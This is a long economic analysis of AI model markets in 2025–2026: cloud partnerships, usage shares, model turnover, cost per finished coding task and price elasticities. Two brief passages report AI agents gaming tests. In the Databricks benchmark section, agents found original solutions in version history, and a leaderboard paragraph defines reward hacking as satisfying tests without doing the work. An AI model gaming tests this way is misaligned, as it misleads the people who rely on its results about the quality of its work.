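A US Federal Trade Commission staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), examined these three relationships. The cloud providers had received equity, rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclude other partners. The makers had agreed to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. The report warned that such terms could make it harder for a maker to change clouds, limit other companies' access to computing and engineers,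 and give the cloud providers sensitive information about the makers' technology and business. It did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments in the industry in April 2024, all involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It then reviewed several under merger law and decided it could not pursue those with Anthropic or OpenAI. It found that Amazon's deal with Anthropic was too small to meet its tests, that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The European Commission also concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

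Under merger law, regulators examine whether one company has gained control or influence over another, but the FTC staff's concerns don't depend on that. A model maker can be legally independent and still find it very expensive to leave its cloud provider. All these findings predate the enormous computing contracts of 2026.

Exclusive arrangements shaped who could sell which model. In 2025 Google was the only host of Gemini, and among the three big clouds only Microsoft sold OpenAI's main models. Amazon and Google both sold Claude, and Microsoft began selling it around the end of the year. The partnerships also made the market less concentrated in one respect, because money from Amazon and Google helped Anthropic grow into a rival to OpenAI.

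### Who entered

The number of makers in 2025 fits this pattern, in which it is expensive to lead and cheap to enter lower down. Demirer and colleagues counted ten makers of closed models on OpenRouter by April 2025 and still ten in December. Their count keeps makers that stop selling, so the unchanged total means that no new closed-model maker appeared in those eight months. The number of open-weight makers reached 75 by December.

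The count of 75 overstates how many companies train models from scratch, because some only modified other people's. It also leaves out the thousands who publish models that no host sells. Usage is much less evenly spread than you would expect from that count. Seven of the ten largest open-weight makers on OpenRouter are in China, and those seven had 83% of all open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

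OpenRouter's count of hosts rose from 78 to 131 over the following year. The starting figure is lower than the 90 that Demirer and colleagues counted in December 2025, probably because their total includes hosts that had left. Hosts compete almost entirely over the popular models. In the month to 6 December 2025, 137 open-weight models had a single host and only 14 had ten or more.

### How often the leader changes

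The lead on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50% early in the year. Google passed Anthropic after launching Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 and had just over 40% by the middle of the year. In late August xAI, the maker of Grok, took customers from both with a cheap programming model. Individual models were replaced even faster. The ten leading models of December 2025 had around 60% of tokens that month, about 30% in September and none in February, before any had been released.

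The changes were larger in 2026. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers the applications that use the company's gateway, and values all tokens at list price:

| Share on Vercel's gateway | April 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, tokens | nearly 40% | 24% | 11% |
| DeepSeek, tokens | under 1% | – | about 25% |
| Four open-weight makers, tokens | 11% | 29% | 36% |
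| Four open-weight makers, spending | under 4% | under 4% | 8.6% |
| Anthropic, spending | over 60% | over 60% | 65% |

In August, open-weight models reached 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in Vercel's data, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). By November, the half-life of a model on Vercel's gateway was six weeks, according to *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026).

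Large companies seem to switch models quickly too. Between late September and early November, Claude Opus 5.5's share of the closed-model tokens passing through Databricks' gateway rose from 7.2% to 38%, according to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026). AI agents write the site's articles and no human reads them before publication, so the exact size of the rise is less certain than the other figures here. A steep rise is still plausible, because the site's other figures from the same index agree with a journalist's account in Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), and Databricks does track Opus 5.5 separately. Le Fil IA also reports that customers had been shifting toward OpenAI's GPT-6 models until Opus 5.5 came out.

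The lead in spending on OpenRouter has also changed hands. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenAI passed Anthropic in September and that Google passed Anthropic on 30 November, for the first time in 2026. Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026) attributes Google's lead to its new Gemini 4 models. Google's share of combined spending on the two companies' models rose by more than ten percentage points in a week, to 51.5%. The leading model by tokens can lose usage just as quickly. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* put one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash far ahead of every other model in the week to 7 December, though its tokens had fallen 28% from the week before.

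The leading model changes more often than the leading company, because a maker often replaces its own model. The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, calculated that the average frontier model keeps its lead for 41 days. Epoch's list of records gives a similar average of about 53 days for September 2024 to June 2026, but OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records in that period. Google held the top score for only 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days that autumn, so OpenAI held it for 94% of the period before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took over in June 2026. OpenAI later regained the record with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic retook it in November with Fable 5.2.

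The leading models are closer together when ranked by human votes. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, which uses a rating system like that of chess. With a 22-point gap, voters would prefer the first model to the fourth about 53% of the time. OpenAI ranked fourth on Arena that month but had the top score on Epoch's index. Which company leads depends on the test, and small differences in quality are enough to change the order.

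### Whether turnover keeps the leaders in check

A company with half the market has little power over its customers if it could lose them next month. There is good evidence that buyers leave. Google lost almost three-quarters of its token share on Vercel in three months. Databricks, which has thousands of engineers, made GLM 5.2 its default coding engine after finding that it matched Anthropic's Opus at a lower cost, according to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*. Rivals may also react to such losses. The open-weight share of tokens on models that Databricks hosts rose from 7.3% in July to about 33% in September, then leveled off near 31% as OpenAI cut its prices sharply. Le Monde Informatique notes that the timing doesn't prove the price cuts caused the leveling off.

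Spending has been much steadier than token use. In July, 81% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway went to models added in the previous six months, yet Anthropic has taken more than 60% of spending in every month Vercel has measured. In coding, Anthropic took over 80% of spending, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens. Anthropic's average price per token rose from 3.4 times that of all other makers in June to 4.4 times in July, partly because its expensive Fable 5 model went back on sale.

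A high price doesn't alone show that competition has failed. Changing models on Vercel takes one line of code, so customers who paid Anthropic's prices presumably thought its models were worth it. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models mostly kept their launch prices, and that better successors often launched at the same price. The leading makers therefore competed mainly on quality in 2025. A leader that stopped improving its models would probably lose customers quickly, at least on the gateways. Turnover in the lead puts less pressure on prices as long as one maker's models stay clearly better for the most valuable work.

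Gateway customers are also the easiest to lose, while businesses that buy directly or through a cloud contract may be slower to move. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%, in Ramp's count of American businesses, which covers direct buyers. Anthropic was still ahead in October.

Rapid turnover may even help keep the number of leading makers small. In the invented example, a maker that sells 10,000 trillion tokens of a model over a full year has an average cost of $0.70 per million. If a rival's model replaces it after six weeks, it sells only about 1,150 trillion tokens and the average cost rises to about $2.23. Makers limit the expense by reusing data, code and earlier models, so a new release rarely costs as much as starting from scratch. But they still have to pay for the next model before the last one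 has had long to earn money. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set a record on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026. If one of them could no longer afford to compete, the lead would pass among fewer companies.

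## How buyers weigh capability against price

Many buyers pay several times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for its rivals', even on gateways where switching is easy. This can be sensible if the more expensive model makes fewer mistakes and mistakes are expensive to fix.

### The cost of a finished task

Suppose a buyer gives a model a task. The model's bill comes to c, and the model succeeds with probability p. When it fails, someone has to notice the mistake and repair it or redo the work, which costs L on average. Then

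expected cost per finished task = c + (1 − p) × L

Take two invented models. The first costs $0.10 a task and fails 20% of the time, and the second costs $2 and fails 5% of the time. If a failure costs $5 to put right, a finished task costs $1.10 with the cheap model and $2.25 with the expensive one. If a failure costs $100, the figures are $20.10 and $7. The expensive model is the better buy whenever

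L > extra cost per task ÷ extra success rate

which here is $1.90 ÷ 0.15, or about $13.

### The Databricks coding benchmark

Databricks estimated c and p for many models on its own engineers' work, using a method that Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*. They collected recent pull requests, or code changes submitted for colleagues to review, and kept those that people had written, that changed only a few parts of the code and that came with good tests. They then rewrote each description to state the goal without giving away the solution. An agent worked until it declared the task finished, and the team ran tests that the agent had not seen. A few early scores were suspiciously high because agents could find the original solution in the project's version history. The team cut off access to the history and checked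 every task by hand.

In the version of 10 November 2026, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 89.1% of the tasks. Le Monde Informatique reports that Luna cost $0.05 per task on average and Opus 5.5 cost $1.62. Le Fil IA gives the same figures for both models and adds that Claude Fable 5.1 had the top score, 96%, at $7.47 per task, while Meta's Muse Wonder passed 95% at $1.53.

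The table applies the formula to these figures, with pass rates rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per task | Expected cost if L = $10 | L = $50 | L = $200 | L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 89% | $0.05 | $1.15 | $5.55 | $22.05 | $110.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | $1.62 | $2.72 | $7.12 | $23.62 | $111.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 95% | $1.53 | $2.03 | $4.03 | $11.53 | $51.53 |
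| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96% | $7.47 | $7.87 | $9.47 | $15.47 | $47.47 |

Fable costs $7.42 more per task than Luna and fails seven fewer times in a hundred, so it is the better buy only when a failure costs more than about $106. Counting the cost of failures, Muse Wonder is the cheapest of the four models when a failure costs between about $25 and $594, and Fable beats it only above that range. For an engineer who costs $100 an hour, the range equals 15 minutes to six hours of lost work. Few coding failures waste most of a working day, which may be why Fable 5.1's share of closed-model tokens on Databricks' gateway fell from 5.5% to 0.6% between late September and early November, despite its top score.

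These thresholds are imprecise because the benchmark seems to be small. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3, passed 93.1% of the tasks. If each model tried each task once, the smallest benchmark that could produce both 89.1% and 93.1% has 101 tasks. On a benchmark of that size, Fable would have passed only one more task than Muse Wonder, which could easily be luck. Gaba and colleagues warn that differences of a couple of points often even out in real work. Fable would lead Luna by seven tasks, but allowing for chance, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to fourteen percentage points. The failure cost above which Fable beats Luna could then be anywhere from $53 to $742.

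A buyer with reliable automatic tests could give every task to Luna and pass only the failures to Muse Wonder, for about $0.05 + 0.11 × $1.53 = $0.22 per task. The result would be at least as good as using Muse Wonder for everything, since only the tasks that both models fail would remain unsolved. The tasks that Luna fails are probably harder than average, but even if Muse Wonder cost three times as much on them, the total would be $0.55. However, the buyer needs the tests before the work is done. Databricks had them because an engineer had already finished each task.

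### Cheap tokens and expensive tasks

Token prices are a poor guide to c. When Gaba and colleagues ran the benchmark in July, Opus 4.8's tokens cost about 1.7 times as much as those of Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model. But Sonnet 5 read more and worked longer, using 1.9 times as many tokens. It cost $2.09 per task against $1.94 for Opus, and passed 81% of the tasks against 87%, so Opus is the better choice at any value of L. An extreme case in November was Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has a low price per token but took an average of 140 turns per task and cost $11.97, more than Fable.

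PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) also argues that, for agents in general, the number of steps and the failure rate matter far more than the price per token.

The harness, the code around a model that gives it instructions and controls its tools, also changes the cost. Databricks ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and in a simpler harness called Pi, which sent the model about a third as much text per turn. The Decoder reports that Claude Code cost 2.08 times as much as Pi and passed 87% of the tasks, against Pi's 85%. If Claude Code cost the $1.94 above, Pi saved about $1 per task, so it was the better choice unless a failure cost more than about $50. EconoTimes' *Databricks says coding agent changes cut AI costs by about half* (2026) reports that Databricks later halved its costs at comparable quality, without changing models, by lowering its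 agents' reasoning effort and moving them to lighter harnesses.

The November benchmark shows each model only in Claude Code or in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, whichever gave the better result. Buyers using a lighter harness could probably pay less than the published figures, but even at half its published cost, Opus 5.5 would still be 16 times as expensive as Luna.

### Why Opus 5.5 led when Luna matched it

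By early November, Opus 5.5 was the most used closed model on Databricks' gateway, although Luna had the same pass rate on the benchmark at about 1/32 of the cost.

Measuring usage in tokens doesn't explain Opus 5.5's lead over Luna. A model that uses more tokens per task looks more popular than it is, but Opus probably used slightly fewer than Luna. Luna's list prices, $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, are a fortieth of Opus's, but its cost per task was about a thirty-second of Opus's. Unless the two models' caching differed a lot, Luna needed more tokens to do the same work. Counting tasks instead of tokens would make Opus's lead larger.

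Most customers also chose without seeing these scores, because Databricks published its index on 16 November, two weeks after its usage data ended. Customers could easily compare Opus 5.5 with the Claude model they already had, and on that comparison it looked very good. Its input and output tokens cost 20% less than Opus 5's and its cache reads 60% less, and Anthropic claimed typical workloads would cost about 40% less overall (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Databricks measured a saving of 29% per session over the previous Opus and made Opus 5.5 the default in its engineers' Claude Code. It had refused the previous upgrade, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because the improvement didn't justify the extra cost. Databricks weighed capability against price carefully, but in these decisions it was choosing between successive Claude models.

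Defaults probably matter a lot. According to Gaba and colleagues, Databricks' default models had always been the most expensive ones, even though about a quarter of its engineers' requests to coding agents were simple and about 60% were of medium difficulty. Habit can't fully explain which models buyers use, because Opus 5.5 was new in September and customers moved to it within weeks. But a company can switch thousands of engineers to another model at once by changing one default.

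Opus 5.5 may also be better at work that the benchmark leaves out. Databricks chose self-contained changes with good tests, which excludes long or vaguely specified projects. *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, compares the previous generation on a broader set of tests. Opus 5 scored 51 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 37. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt this index in late October, and Opus 5.5 led the new version with 58. The gap between the newer models may be smaller, but a 14-point difference is unlikely to have vanished in one generation. Luna has most likely caught up on ordinary coding but not on everything else.

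Finally, Opus 5.5 costs only $1.57 more per task than Luna, which is what an engineer on $100 an hour costs for 57 seconds. If Opus saves the engineer a minute of reading, correcting or re-prompting, that saving covers the extra cost, though pass rates don't measure it. This argument fails when nobody is waiting for the answer. A company that runs 100,000 such tasks a month automatically would pay $162,000 for Opus 5.5 and $5,000 for Luna.

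OpenRouter's customers, who include many developers of automated apps, treated the two models differently. In the 30 days to 7 December, OpenRouter processed about as many tokens with Luna (32.9 trillion) as with Opus 5.5 (32.2 trillion), but Opus 5.5 earned roughly 40 times as much if the two models' customers sent similar mixes of tokens.

Broader ability and the small extra cost per person probably explain most of Opus 5.5's lead on Databricks. The available data can't separate their effects from those of defaults or customers' trust in a supplier they already use.

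### Better for everyone or better for some

Economists call a difference between products vertical if every buyer would choose the same one at equal prices, and horizontal if buyers would still choose differently. In the formula, differences between models are vertical when the same model has the highest p on every task. Buyers may still choose different models when prices differ, because their values of L differ. In the table, everyone would agree that Fable is the best model, but most would still buy a cheaper one.

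Smolin's article on AI pricing describes a market in which buyers who gain little from each answer move to a cheap open-weight model, while those who gain a lot stay with the premium one. The maker of the premium model does best by cutting prices for the customers in between, who are the most likely to leave or to split their work across both models.

The evidence for vertical differences is good. In the July benchmark, the models fell into three tiers. The top tier handled every kind of task, and the lower tiers remained effective on common ones. But models also differ horizontally, even when they come from the same maker. In September tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a benchmark of business automation, compared with 60% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On another benchmark, of professional tasks in 44 occupations, Astra's rating was about 45 points lower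 than Sol's. On a chess-style scale, this means that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may simply have done less work.

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also rank differently depending on the test. Fable is seven points ahead on Databricks' code, but Franzen reports that Opus beat it on some of the main tests of agents, at a 60% lower price per token. A buyer who read only one of these results could reasonably choose either model, depending on which result it was.

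### What a point of capability costs

Demirer and colleagues estimated how price rises with capability across the whole market. They took the list prices of 152 models sold through OpenRouter in 2025 and matched them with an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index, which combined eight tests into a score out of 100. The simplest version of their regression is

log(price per million input tokens) = constant + 0.039 × index score

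Each extra point goes with a price about 3.9% higher. This compounds, so ten points add about 48% and eighteen points double the price.

Capability alone explained only a tenth of the variation in log prices. The equation relating price to capability implies that a model scoring 70 should cost about ten times as much as one scoring 10, which is roughly the capability gap between the best model of 2025 and GPT-3.5. The most expensive tenth of models actually cost 50 to 150 times as much as the cheapest tenth.

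The most important other factor was whether a model was open-weight. Adding this to the regression, along with how much text a model can read and whether it can reason before answering, raised the explained share of price variation from 10% to 42%. Also controlling for the maker and the model's age raised it to about 60%. At the same score, open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones. The discount ranged from 85% to 91% in other versions of the regression.

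A buyer who switched to an open-weight model would not necessarily have saved 87%, because the regression uses the list price of input tokens and ignores how many tokens each model needs. In Databricks' July benchmark, the open-weight GLM 5.2 was statistically tied with Opus 4.8 and cost $1.28 per task against $1.94, a saving of 34%. This comparison covers only two models, from a later year, but it shows how much smaller the saving per task can be than the discount per token.

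The regression also does not show that capability causes the higher price. Better models are often larger and cost more to run, so the 3.9% figure reflects both what buyers will pay for quality and what that quality costs to supply. Similarly, part of the open-weight discount reflects competition among hosts.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two reasons why buyers didn't all move to much cheaper models that looked equally good. The index may miss real differences in capability, or buyers may value open-weight models less because of worries about brand, privacy and support. Many OpenRouter customers have since moved to open-weight models, but closed models still receive most of the spending there, as Smolin's theory would predict if customers kept closed models for their most valuable tasks.

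### What buyers pay for different kinds of work

In the same OpenRouter data, programmers used the most capable models in the month to 6 December 2025, with an average capability score of 51, followed by scientific users at 47. Trivia averaged 37 and translation 32. The best model scored above 70, but at least nine-tenths of all tokens went to models scoring about 60 or less.

Price did not follow capability closely. Customers working on search engine optimization (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) paid the most, at $1.40 per million input tokens. Their models averaged below 47 on the capability index, lower than the models programmers used at a lower price. Legal work cost only $0.16, about the same as translation. If models differed only in overall quality, the buyers who paid the most should have received the most capable models. The search optimization customers either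 valued something the index leaves out or weren't comparing prices.

The legal figure is surprising because a mistake in a contract can be very expensive, so under the formula, lawyers would choose the best model they could find. Perhaps most of the legal tokens on OpenRouter came from bulk work such as sorting documents, where each mistake does little harm, or perhaps lawyers checked everything and so lost little when a model was wrong. The data don't show which, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers rather than law firms. The prices also ignore discounts for cached input, so they overstate what programmers paid if their agents re-read a lot of text.

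According to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), writing software was the largest task on OpenRouter in November 2026, with 16.2% of all spending. The American model Opus 5.5 received 22% of that spending, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, came second with 10.1%. Chinese models led in tokens across all tasks, however. In the week of 16 November, the six Chinese models among the nine most used processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones processed 19 trillion.

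Opus 5.5 clearly leads in software, but customers must have divided their spending there among at least nine models, since no other model had more than 10.1% of it. Some customers were presumably doing routine edits and others difficult design work, so L takes many different values even within one task. Software also made up less than a sixth of OpenRouter's spending, and its buyers' preferences are weak evidence of what other buyers prefer.

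### What the indices leave out

An index is a weighted average, and the people who build it choose the weights. The October version of the Artificial Analysis index gave equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Suppose one model scores 80 in coding and 40 in the other three areas, and another scores 55 in all four. The second has the higher index, 55 against 50, but a software company would do better with the first.

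The choice of tests can also change the gap between models. The same rebuild widened the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one from 3 points to 12. About 60% of the new index comes from tests whose questions or answers are private. Gaba and colleagues note that solutions to public tests leak into training data over time. If this helped open-weight models more, their earlier scores were too high. But the new tests may just be harder, which would widen the gap even without leaks.

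The 87% discount compares open and closed models at the same score on older tests, so it would be overstated if those tests flatter open models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, seven of the eight tests in the index used for the comparison are now legacy evaluations, and the eighth no longer counts toward the index. If the old tests flattered open-weight models by nine points, the amount by which the gap in scores widened in October, then at 3.9% a point that would justify closed models costing about 42% more. They cost more than seven times as much, so a measurement error of that size would explain only a small part of the price gap.

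Demirer and colleagues add that going from 20 to 21 and going from 60 to 61 may not be equal improvements, and a buyer may gain nothing from either. But an improvement that lets a model pass a company's main task for the first time is worth a great deal to that company, wherever it falls on the scale.

People's preferences don't always agree with test scores. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, found in the first week of November that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led both Artificial Analysis's index and the Arena ranking, but OpenAI's models ranked higher on standardized tests than in people's votes. People vote for answers they like to read, while tests measure whether answers are correct. A company building a customer-service chatbot might care about both.

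A pass rate also counts all failures equally, whereas L depends heavily on how a model fails. Two models that each fail 10% of tasks have the same pass rate. If every failure of the first triggers an error message and costs $5 to fix, failures add an average of $0.50 to the cost of a task. If half the failures of the second go unnoticed until a customer complains and cost $500 each, while the other half cost $5 each, failures add an average of $25.25.

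Some newer measures try to separate kinds of failure. Artificial Analysis bases 5% of its main index on how well a model avoids making up answers to factual questions. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* covers 322 tasks, compares harnesses, and reports how often agents refuse a task on safety grounds and how often they reward hack, which means satisfying the test without doing the work properly. One of its three benchmarks, FrontierCode, measures whether a codebase's maintainer would accept the agent's change, a stricter standard than passing the tests.

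Gaba and colleagues recommend that companies build their own benchmarks from code changes they have already merged. These benchmarks would measure p on the company's own work, using tasks that no model has trained on. Building such benchmarks is harder outside programming, where there is usually no set of tests to run. A company that uses models to draft contracts or marketing copy has to pay people to judge the drafts, and may have to do so again each time a new model comes out.

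## How demand moves when a price changes or a new model arrives

When a good model gets cheaper, customers can move existing work to it or give it work that used to be too expensive to automate. Moving existing work takes business from other models, while new work makes the market larger. Prices and token counts are public, but it is hard to tell from them how much of each is happening.

### Measuring the response to a price

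Own-price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity customers buy when a product's own price rises by 1%. For large changes, economists use logarithms:

elasticity = ln(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price)

Price elasticity is normally negative. If a model's price halves and its customers use twice as many tokens, the elasticity is −1 and spending stays the same. At −0.5, the same price cut raises token use by 41% and lowers spending by 29%. At −2, token use quadruples and spending doubles.

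Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity of one product when the price of another rises by 1%. It is positive if customers switch between the two and close to zero if they don't see them as alternatives.

Comparing cheap models with expensive ones gives a misleading estimate of how price affects demand, because better models tend to cost more. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and a better one costs $5, and each sells 100 trillion tokens. Price seems to make no difference, yet the better model might lose half its customers if its price went up to $10. Estimates that ignore quality therefore usually understate how strongly customers respond to price.

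This probably explains a very low estimate from late 2025. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter. They found that a 10% lower price went with 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about −0.06, according to BestHub's summary, *What 1,000 Trillion Tokens Reveal About the Rise of Open‑Source LLMs* (the title overstates the sample tenfold). BestHub concludes that most users care more about capability than cost. But the elasticity could be just as low if users cared a lot about both and the expensive models were good enough to be worth the money.

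### Hosts that sell the same model

Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. Prices differ between hosts and change as hosts enter, leave or revise their rates. Each of the 32,539 observations gives one host's tokens for one model on one day in 2025.

Their regression relates the logarithm of tokens to the logarithms of price, latency (the wait for the first token), throughput (tokens per second after that) and the longest input the host accepts. Each coefficient is therefore an elasticity. The researchers ran it with three sets of controls:

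| Coefficient on | A baseline for each day | Baselines for each day and each model | Baselines for each model on each day and each host's version of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −0.55 | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Latency | −0.11 | −0.31 | −0.13 |
| Throughput | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Longest input | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

With only a baseline for each day, the regression gives a price elasticity of −0.55, but it still compares good models with bad ones. Giving each model its own baseline removes lasting differences in quality and nearly doubles the figure. The strictest version measures whether a host sells more of a model than usual on days when its price is lower, relative to other hosts of that model on the same day. The elasticity is then −1.11, so a 10% higher price goes with about 10% fewer tokens.

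The standard error is 0.22, which leaves a plausible range from about −0.7 to −1.5, so these data don't show whether a host would gain or lose revenue by cutting its price. Latency matters less than price. A 10% longer wait goes with roughly 1% fewer tokens. The throughput coefficient is hard to interpret because heavy demand slows a host down.

An elasticity near −1 is low for sellers of the same product. If customers shopped around carefully, a host that undercut the others by a few percent would win most of the business. Some customers may stick with a host they trust or never compare prices, and a low-priced host may run out of capacity.

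OpenRouter's own software also affects the estimate. Customers can name a host or let OpenRouter choose one, and its choice depends partly on price. If a router gave each host a share of requests inversely proportional to its price, the strictest regression would find an elasticity of exactly −1 even if customers ignored price. The router's response matters as much as a customer's to a host deciding what to charge, but the estimate may reflect routing more than how much buyers care about price.

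The researchers use the result to argue against a short-run Jevons paradox in AI. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. For this to happen with AI, total demand would need an elasticity beyond −1. Total demand should be clearly less elastic than demand for individual hosts, because customers can easily switch hosts, but the market as a whole gains tokens only when somebody does more with AI. The study did not estimate total demand, so this is an inference. The researchers also allow that year-on-year price falls could have much larger effects, since firms take time to find new uses.

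### Open-weight and closed models as separate groups

Comparing hosts doesn't work for closed models, whose prices rarely change. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) found that 6% of closed models changed price between 22 August and 19 November 2026.

Lisk (2026) tried to include both groups in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, an undergraduate thesis at New York University. The weekly data cover 53 models from 24 August 2025 to 22 February 2026. Changes in each model's price over time made up only 0.02% of the variation in prices, so Lisk combined each maker's models into flagship, balanced and value products. Across the resulting 20 products, price changes over time made up 23% of the variation.

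Lisk then fitted a nested-logit model. In an ordinary logit model, customers who leave a product spread across all the others in proportion to their size. A nested model puts products into groups and lets customers prefer alternatives in the same group. Lisk's groups were open-weight and closed models:

ln(product's share) − ln(share outside OpenRouter) = α × ln(price) + σ × ln(product's share of its group) + terms for quality and week

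If σ is 0, the groups make no difference. As σ approaches 1, customers who leave a product nearly always choose another from the same group. Lisk estimated σ at 0.78 and α at −0.211. For a very small product, the own-price elasticity is α ÷ (1 − σ), or about −0.96. The elasticity is weaker for products with a large share of their group, and the average was −0.78.

When one product's price rose by 10%, use of a typical rival in the same group rose by about 1.3%, while use of a product in the other group rose by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within a group than between groups, with a plausible range of 10 to 49 times.

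The own-price figure is less reliable than this ratio. OpenRouter's data don't show how many tokens customers bought elsewhere, so Lisk assumed that the whole market was twice the size of OpenRouter. If the market is 1.5 times OpenRouter's size, the elasticity is −1.10 and the ratio hardly changes. At 2.5 times, the ratio nearly quadruples, and at three times the model fails, implying that customers buy more when prices rise.

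Lisk also tried to correct for the link between price and quality by predicting prices from other facts, such as the number of rival products and the ratings of a maker's other models. In the version without groups, this moved the elasticity from −0.72 to −0.50. If the only bias came from better models costing more, the correction should have moved the estimate away from zero. Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a product's average price falls whenever its customers shift to its cheaper models. It isn't clear that the method removes both biases.

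If the elasticity really was −0.78, makers were charging too little to maximize their short-run profit. A 10% price increase would have cut the number of tokens they had to serve by about 7% and raised revenue by 2%. Lisk suggests that they kept prices low to attract users, collect data and get developers to build around their models. The estimate may also understate how strongly demand responds to price.

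### Whether the open-weight surge contradicts the two groups

Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in the week of 1 December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Most of that rise came after Lisk's data ended, and at first sight it is hard to reconcile with the idea that open-weight and closed models barely compete.

In Lisk's model, if every open-weight model became cheaper by the same factor, their use relative to closed models would rise by that factor to the power of 0.211. The actual ratio went from 31:69 to 78:22, an increase of about 7.9 times. For price alone to cause that, open-weight models would have had to become about 18,000 times cheaper (7.9^(1 ÷ 0.211)). Even at the most price-sensitive end of Lisk's range, the factor is about 1,500. Prices didn't fall nearly that much, so either Lisk's model had stopped describing the market or something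 other than price drove the change.

Better quality probably explains much of the change. OpenRouter notes that in January and February only a few labs had models that worked well as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models became good enough later in the year. An elasticity measures how demand responds to price when everything else is held fixed, so it can't predict what happens when a cheap model becomes able to do a job for the first time.

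The surge was also mostly new work. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first of those weeks and 250 trillion in the last. Closed models lost share even though their weekly use, calculated from these totals and the shares, grew about 15-fold, from about 3.7 to 55 trillion tokens. Open-weight use grew from about 1.7 to 195 trillion. Some of the new open-weight work would presumably have gone to closed models if the cheap ones had not existed, but the totals aren't enough to estimate how much.

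So the surge doesn't disprove Lisk's result for the winter of 2025–26, but that result was a poor guide to the rest of the year. OpenAI's prices suggest that the two groups were competing by the summer. On 30 July it cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. OpenAI published a chart comparing models by quality and cost per task, and Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, observes that without the cut Luna would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to lower running costs. Competition and lower costs could both explain it.

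### Discounts on closed models

Temporary discounts are useful evidence because they change a closed model's price without changing the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenRouter customers could buy Luna and OpenAI's mid-sized Terra at a discount, while the flagship Sol stayed at full price. *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an OpenRouter analysis from August, reports that token volume rose 13.8-fold for Luna, 5.6-fold for Terra and 1.1-fold for Sol. Sol is a rough control, and its small increase makes it unlikely that general growth in the use of OpenAI's models explains the larger increases.

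This response is much stronger than the regressions predict. With an elasticity of −1.11, Luna's price would have had to fall by 91% to raise its use 13.8-fold, but its list price was cut by only 80%. A single model can gain customers from every other model on the platform, so demand for it should be more elastic than demand for a group of products.

OpenAI's Luna and Terra together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of OpenRouter's tokens. About three-quarters of that gain came from other companies and the rest from other OpenAI models. Most of the large makers still handled more tokens during the discounts, though Anthropic handled fewer. The discounts seem to have both taken work from rivals and added new work, but market shares don't show how much of each.

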